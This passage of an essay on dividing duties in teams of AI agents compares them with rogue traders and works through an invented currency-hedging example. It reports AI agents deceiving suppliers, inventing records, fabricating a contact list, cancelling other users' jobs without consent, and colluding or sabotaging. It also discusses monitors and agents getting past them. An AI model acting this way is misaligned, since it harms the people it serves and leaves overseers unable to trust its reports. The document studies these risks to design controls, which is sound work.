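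Newer models are not necessarily easier to supervise. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three recent models each ran a vending machine in a year-long simulation. All three made money and deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A manager that judged them only by profit would have been pleased with them, as Leeson's managers were with him.

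### Supervising a thousand agents

Anthropic took a different approach with a much larger team. In September 2026 it had published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check line by line. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the proof took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents then reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long. Anthropic started them off with the 60 main statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first proof.

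One agent led 999 helpers. It divided the problem and assigned the parts, and helpers asked it about unclear tasks. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record what they had finished. In the earlier project, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of what the others had done.

Anthropic used several safeguards rather than depending on the lead agent to keep its 999 helpers in order. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access and could reach the outside only through a gateway that passed requests to the language model, the database and the shared proof. A classifier, a separate program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every command and file edit before it ran. Another monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Martin writes that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

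A helper worked on its own copy of the proofs and asked to merge its work into the shared version, where a separate grader tested whether the proof was valid. Agents wrote their own entries in the record of finished work, which would be a weakness in a bank. This mattered less here because an agent that wrongly recorded a proof as finished could not make the grader accept it.

Few businesses have anything as reliable as a proof checker. A program can confirm that a payment matches an order, but it cannot judge whether the company should have placed the order. The successful proof is also little evidence of how well the classifier and the monitor would catch an agent trying to get past them. The arrangement is still a useful model for work that software can check, because the lead agent organises the team without also serving as the safeguard.

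### Agents that serve different people

All these teams had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each served a different person but had to share something, as when several researchers' agents draw on one computing budget. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The table shows average results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could communicate.

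| What the agents shared | Measure of success | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Calendar of a full clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

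In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

As the number of researchers sharing the budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. On average, between two and three agents were active in a team of four, and fewer than two in a team of sixteen.

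Agents running on GPT and Qwen models overstepped by cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without their consent, about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher because an agent was finally setting priorities. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own raised the scores of Claude teams of every size. In teams of four and eight, a lead instructed to rank jobs by value outscored the coordinator.

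In the clinic, agents that had the relevant facts often still failed to act on them. Among patients whose facts arrived over several calls and whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time, at least one agent knew everything relevant in 80% of cases, and the agent handling the booking did in 57%. Often that agent offered a later day instead of moving one of today's routine appointments. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent a short procedure under which it had to offer urgent patients only a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators, which did not have the procedure.

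Having a lead agent did not help when the problem was unread messages. In the personal-assistant setting, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but in many runs the message had not yet reached the text it was working from. When the researchers simply reran failed team runs with Opus 5, the teams honoured the request 46% of the time. The rate was 47% when only a lead could place the order, and 73% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The equivalent for a checking agent would be a gate that blocks approval until the agent has opened the evidence.

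### Deference without fear

The agents that noticed missed sepsis cases and carried on behaved much like bank staff who followed procedure without escalating, but for different reasons. Staff at Allfirst faced Rusnak's threats, and some at UBS hoped to become traders. An agent that defers has no job or bonus to lose. Anthropic suspected that many of the shop's problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful, so they made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

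The remedies for bank staff and AI agents therefore differ. Banks can reward staff for reporting a fraud, protect them from reprisals, or move them away from the traders they check. These measures should not matter to an agent, but an instruction can change its behaviour overnight, as the clinic's procedure did. Allfirst's managers could not have changed the habits of a frightened back office so quickly.

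One instruction can undo the effect of another. If the orchestrator says that a problem is already being handled, a checking agent may drop it, even without a threat or favour. Tony Railton and William Steward kept asking questions because the figures did not make sense to them, but an agent may stop at the first plausible answer unless its instructions specify what evidence would settle the question.

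Deference does not explain every failure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and poor coordination in experiments with groups of Claude agents, so a company also has to plan for agents acting together, as the traders did at National Australia Bank. Urging every agent to take more responsibility could do harm, since some already cancel other people's work without being asked. It is safer to name one agent for each decision and state what it may stop and whom it must tell. The company can then plant a fault and check whether that agent stops the work or only mentions the fault in its notes and approves the work anyway.

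## Dividing duties in an AI team: a worked example

A German machine manufacturer expects its American customers to pay it $50 million at the end of September. Its costs are in euros, so in March it decides to fix the exchange rate with forward contracts, in which a bank agrees to buy the dollars at a set rate on a later date. At $1.25 per euro, the $50 million is worth €40 million. If the dollar weakens to $1.30 per euro, it is worth only €38.46 million, and without the contracts the manufacturer would lose €1.54 million.

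The company assigns a team of AI agents to sell the dollars to three banks in five lots of $10 million. The banks pay the company collateral if the dollar weakens, and the company pays them collateral if it strengthens.

The company and all its figures are invented. The example shows how the controls from the trading cases might fit together. Nobody has tested the improved layout.

### One agent with all the keys

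In the weak layout, a forecasting agent estimates the dollar income and a pricing agent collects quotes. The orchestrator logs in to the banks' dealing platforms, places the orders, keeps the register of trades and reads the banks' emails. It also tells the checking agent what to check. A finance manager reads a weekly summary.

One Monday the orchestrator sends the fifth order to Bank C, and the connection fails before the bank accepts it. The orchestrator nevertheless records a sale of $10 million at $1.25. This could be an honest mistake, since language models sometimes fabricate answers or lose track of long tasks, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out. An agent under an attacker's control could write the same line on purpose. Either way, the register now contains a fictitious trade, which can get past six checks:

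1. The register accepts the entry without a reference number from the bank, because the agent that placed the order also records it.
2. The orchestrator asks the checking agent to verify that the register shows five sales totalling $50 million, which it does.
3. The orchestrator receives four confirmations and lists the fifth as "pending". The checking agent has no way to ask Bank C.
4. The dollar weakens to $1.30. Bank C would owe about €308,000 in collateral on a real contract, but it pays nothing. The orchestrator reports a delay at the bank.
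5. In August a customer asks to pay $10 million a month late, so the orchestrator moves the fifth trade's settlement date to October. Nobody reviews the change, because the total is still $50 million.
6. The manager reads that the company has hedged its whole exposure and that a second agent has checked the register.

The company discovers the gap in October, when it tries to deliver the dollars and Bank C is not expecting them. If the rate is still $1.30, the company gets €7.69 million for them instead of €8 million.

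Agents have kept trusting a false record like this in practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, was asked to look it up and instead created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

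### The same work with the keys divided

In the redesigned layout, no agent has a bank login. A gateway, ordinary software that the agents cannot edit, holds the logins and sends an order only if it fits a plan the treasurer has approved. The plan allows sales of dollars to the three banks, up to $50 million in total. The table shows who does what in each layout.

| Task | Weak layout | Redesigned layout |
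|---|---|---|
| Place an order | Orchestrator | Trading agent proposes it and the gateway sends it |
| Record the order and the bank's reply | Orchestrator | Gateway, in a log that no agent can change |
| Collect confirmations | Orchestrator, from its inbox | A finance department program, directly from each bank |
| Change or cancel a trade | Orchestrator | Trading agent requests it, the controller reviews it, and the log keeps the old version |
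| Pay collateral | Orchestrator | A finance clerk, up to a fixed limit |
| Choose what the checking agent sees | Orchestrator | Finance department |
| Close an unexplained difference | Orchestrator | Financial controller |

The financial controller is a named employee who does not report to the treasurer. She may close a difference only with evidence from the bank. If a difference stays open for two working days, the gateway stops sending new orders. Every two weeks, a fresh agent takes over from the trading agent without any notes from it.

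When the connection to Bank C fails, the gateway logs an order with no reply and blocks the trading agent from resending it. The bank may have accepted the order before the connection failed, and a second order could bring the total to $60 million. That evening the finance department's program downloads each bank's list of open trades and finds four trades, although the log shows five orders. The checking agent, which runs on a different model and has not seen the trading agent's messages, drafts a note for the controller.

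On Tuesday morning the controller calls Bank C on the number in the company's original contract with the bank. The bank has no record of the trade, so the trading agent places the order again. If the rate has moved to $1.255 overnight, the company receives about €32,000 less than it would have on Monday.

The first check could fail if Bank C is new and nobody has added it to the download program, a gap like the one that let Klein's future-dated trades through at Macquarie. If the dollar then weakens, the clerk notices that Bank C has paid no collateral. If the trading agent asks to change the settlement date in August, the controller calls the bank about it. The fresh agent could also find the gap, as long as it starts from the treasurer's list of approved banks instead of the faulty download.

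The collateral limit would not catch this entry, because a trade that does not exist requires no collateral. The limit is meant to catch the agents selling far more dollars than they should. Suppose the clerk can pay €1 million before the treasurer has to approve more. With $50 million sold, the company reaches that limit if the dollar strengthens by about 2.4%, to roughly $1.22 per euro. If the gateway failed and the agents sold $200 million, a move of about 0.6% would be enough.

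Neither confirmation nor the log would reveal a wrong forecast. If American customers are going to pay only $35 million, the banks will still accurately confirm all five trades, but the company will have sold $15 million that it does not have. If the dollar then strengthens to $1.20, buying those dollars costs €500,000 more than the banks pay for them. To find this mistake, someone has to recalculate the exposure from customers' orders and invoices.

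### What the division costs

Suppose the gateway and the download program take 40 working days to build at €800 a day, or €32,000. If the controller spends 20 minutes on differences each working day, that adds about 42 hours over six months, or €3,300 at €80 an hour. Running a second model and starting a fresh agent every two weeks should cost little by comparison.

Dividing the duties also delays the trade. If the exchange rate moves by 0.1% while the treasurer is reading the plan, the euro value of the $50 million rises or falls by about €40,000. The gateway will sometimes block legitimate orders too, as the stricter controls did in Jing's tests.

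These costs are hard to justify by the fictitious trade alone. Without the $10 million hedge, the company loses about €308,000 if the dollar weakens to $1.30 per euro, but gains about €333,000 if it strengthens to $1.20. The company took a risk it did not want, but may have lost nothing on average. The stronger argument for the controls is that an agent with an unrestricted login could do much more damage than one missing hedge.

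A company that makes only five such trades a year probably should not build any of this. The treasurer could call the banks, and a colleague could check the confirmations. The investigators at Allfirst reached a similar conclusion about a currency business too small to pay for its own controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also advises companies to consider a fixed sequence of steps before using an autonomous agent. The design makes more sense for a company that trades many currencies daily and can spread the cost of the gateway over thousands of trades.

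### How official guidance compares

The Australian government funded the Gradient Institute, a research group, to write *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, published in August 2026. Its advice supports much of the redesign:

- Companies should periodically check the facts that agents rely on against an outside source. Calling Bank C does this.
- Shared files should show who created them and on what evidence. A bank reference number would serve this purpose in the register.
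- A system should check an agent's authority at every privileged action, since an earlier agent's request does not prove that anyone authorised it.
- Agents should pass information to one another in fixed fields. An empty field for the bank's reference would have stopped the fifth entry, whereas a sentence saying that the trade was complete would not.

The institute also cites a study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. This is a reason to spend the treasurer's time on the plan.

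The redesign includes routinely replacing a working agent, which the institute's controls for teams that belong to one organisation do not. The institute's closest control is a limit on how long agents can run, meant to stop helpers that keep running after their orchestrator has shut down.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also warns that a company no longer governs the whole system if a customer or supplier starts using an agent. If Bank C used its own agent to answer the controller's question, that agent might repeat whatever the company's agents had told it. The controller therefore needs the bank's official trade record or confirmation from a bank employee who has looked at it.

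Financial regulators' statements in 2025 and 2026 deal mainly with who is responsible for an agent, what it can reach and what records the firm keeps. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, published its latest annual report in December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists suggested practices that include narrow access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading or payment systems. The weak layout plainly conflicts with the last of these, and the redesign might too, since the trading agent's proposals reach the banks through the gateway. FINRA's suggestions are for brokers and do not bind a manufacturer, but they show how cautious a regulator of professional traders is.

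A year earlier, FINRA had suggested logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used, as Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains. Such a log would show that the orchestrator had written the fifth entry, but someone would still have to compare the entry with Bank C's records.

In Britain, the FCA said in December 2025 that it would hold senior managers responsible under its existing rules, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Its guidance of November 2026 keeps that position even if another company supplied the agent. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms must understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls can manage the risks in real time. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments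 instructed by an agent at all. The manufacturer could use this caution by asking each bank to refuse the manufacturer's orders above an agreed total, a limit that would still hold if the gateway failed.

In October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on managing AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on agents. In November, MAS chief Chia Der Jiun warned consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts, and MAS is planning a common protocol for checking an agent's identity and authority, according to Goh's *Don't give AI agents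 your financial accounts login details* (2026). The weak layout gives the orchestrator the kind of login Chia warned about.

ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, similarly recommends a named person responsible for each agent and a kill switch outside the agent's reasoning. These measures would close many of the gaps in the weak layout, but a company could name a responsible person, log every action and install a kill switch, and still have nobody who regularly asks the bank what the company has traded.

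### How far an agent resembles a rogue trader

In *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026), the former head of MAS asks why anyone would give an agent looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager. Q McCallum compares AI agents with rogue traders more fully in an essay on "Rogue Operator Threat". Both act for a company with some independence, and both can do damage for a long time if nobody checks their records. McCallum gives the example of an agent that records sales that never took place. The company finds out only when an investor or a budget review compares the records with reality.

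McCallum expects agents to put more money at risk than rogue traders have, because many more kinds of companies will use them. This is plausible, and most of those companies have no back office. The German manufacturer would have to create a confirmation desk rather than strengthen an existing one, as a bank could.

The essay is less reliable on how the traders were caught. It says the Kobe earthquake exposed Leeson by making his losses impossible to hide, but he hid them for another five weeks, until a clerk from London reconciled the cash. A company can make that check routine by comparing its records with the bank's every evening.

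The comparison is weakest on motive. The traders had jobs, bonuses or reputations to protect, but an agent has none of these, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the threat of dismissal or legal liability does not deter it. The fifth entry survived without any motive, because the orchestrator only had to make a mistake and then give the most likely explanation for each sign of it. Controls that look for guilty behaviour, such as Rusnak's threats to his colleagues, would be of little use here, but comparing records works whether the entry is a lie or an error.

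A company's instructions could also give an agent something like a motive. If the company tells an agent to keep the reported hedge at 100%, the agent would fail at its task by admitting that a trade is missing, but not by calling the trade "pending".

Agents also act much faster than human traders. Kerviel needed two and a half weeks in January 2008 to buy €49 billion of futures. An agent that can place a $10 million order every second would use up a $200 million trading limit in 20 seconds, hours before the evening download. A bank could often rely on a check the next morning, but a company with agents needs limits that apply before an order is sent. Software can also speed up the checks. NAB reconciled its traders' profits with the ledger once a month, whereas the manufacturer's program could compare its log with the banks' lists every few minutes.

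Copies of an agent can also share a flaw, so they may fail together. Suppose a bank has 100 traders, each with an independent 1% chance of going rogue in a given year. It should expect one rogue trader a year on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. If a company runs 100 identical agents with a 1% chance of sharing a serious flaw, it has a 99% chance of no faulty agents and a 1% chance of 100. The average is the same, but a control team that can investigate one trader could not cope with 100 failures at once. This is the extreme case, because real copies receive different tasks and do not behave identically.

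Agents would be easier to investigate than traders in one way, because a company can record every message an agent reads and writes. Nobody has a comparable record of what Leeson was thinking. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the record of a decision may be scattered across several agents, and that a model's written reasoning does not always match what it goes on to do. Someone also has to read the log closely, which Macquarie's supervisors failed to do with their weekly reports.

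Even a complete log may not make an agent's behaviour predictable. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* notes that agents lack employees' tacit knowledge and may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. An experienced treasury clerk would probably know that a dropped connection leaves it unclear whether an order went through, but the company may have to tell the agent this.

The company can also replay the agent's work, which no bank could do with a trader. It could save the state of the system on the Monday of the fifth order, break the connection again in a test environment, and see what the agent writes. It would have to repeat the test many times, because an agent can behave differently from the same starting point. If the agent recorded no false trades in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The test also has to use the same version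 of the model, so FINRA's suggestion to track versions is useful.

### Replacing an agent as a form of required leave

Banks make traders take two weeks off so that someone else has to do their work. As an equivalent for agents, McCallum suggests periodically purging an agent's memory or replacing the agent with a new one. Purging is meant to keep the agent from accumulating too many evolved behaviours.

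Required leave has a different purpose and needs a different procedure. An agent with an empty memory can open the old register, see five trades and carry on. To serve as a check, the fresh agent has to rebuild the position from sources its predecessor could not write to, which in the example are the customers' orders and invoices, the treasurer's plan and the banks' own lists. A program then compares the result with the existing register, and any difference goes to the controller.

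The ban on handover notes must also cover shared files. In AI Village, the false belief that a contact list existed spread through a file, without anyone needing to send a message.

Replacing an agent costs much less than replacing a trader, so a company could do it every day. In the example, a new agent would look at the position within two weeks of a mistake, or after one week on average if mistakes were equally likely on any day. The evening download should reveal a fictitious trade sooner. Replacing the agent is more valuable for mistakes the banks cannot see, such as the forecast of $50 million when customers owe only $35 million.

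If the first agent misread an ambiguous sales contract, a new copy of the same model may well misread it the same way, so the company could use a different vendor's model for every other replacement.

Replacing an agent can lose useful knowledge. The old agent may have learned that Bank B's list arrives late on Fridays, and its successor will raise a false alarm about the delay. The company can put such facts in a manual, as long as a person approves each addition. Without that approval, an agent could use the manual to pass instructions to its successor, and an entry such as "ignore missing collateral from Bank C" could survive every replacement. The argument for this control, like the one for required leave for traders, is based on reasoning rather than a test.

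### Whether people can approve every step

One objection to dividing duties is that people cannot approve everything a team of agents does. *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, a July 2026 white paper by MAS and a group of financial firms, starts from the same problem. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's summary, *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice, so firms need safeguards that work in real time. Family Wealth Report describes the proposed solution as a set of checkpoints that verify and record an agent's action before it happens.

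The objection is right about approving every step. If the manufacturer's agents take 2,000 actions a week and a person spends one minute on each, the reviews take 33 hours. The reviewer would soon approve actions by habit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how repeated requests wear down reviewers' attention until they stop forming their own view of the work.

But few of those 2,000 actions commit the company to anything. Reading an invoice or asking for a quote does not need a person's approval. In the redesign, the treasurer approves one plan, the gateway checks every order against it, and the controller looks at differences and changed trades. The institute similarly recommends that software handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those with large or irreversible effects.

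The limits should apply to money as well as the number of actions. McCallum suggests, for example, requiring a person's approval for more than ten orders an hour. On its own, that rule would let an agent place ten orders of $20 million each without approval. An agent could also get around a limit on the size of each order by splitting a large order into small ones, so the gateway keeps a running total of the orders' value.

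The controller can be overwhelmed too. If she can investigate 20 differences a day and the system produces 30, she will have a backlog of 100 after two working weeks. The institute recommends setting a maximum workload in advance and slowing or pausing agents when reviewers reach it. The company will miss some trades as a result, but the alternative is what happened at Société Générale, where overworked staff cleared alerts on the trader's word.

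The finance director can test whether the controller's workload is realistic by having someone add a fictitious trade to the log once a month, on an unannounced day. The gateway would record the trade as fictitious in a separate file so that nobody delivers dollars against it. If the controller calls the bank, the check works at the current workload. If she accepts an agent's explanation and closes the difference, the company should reduce the number of alerts or hire another person before it lets the agents trade more.
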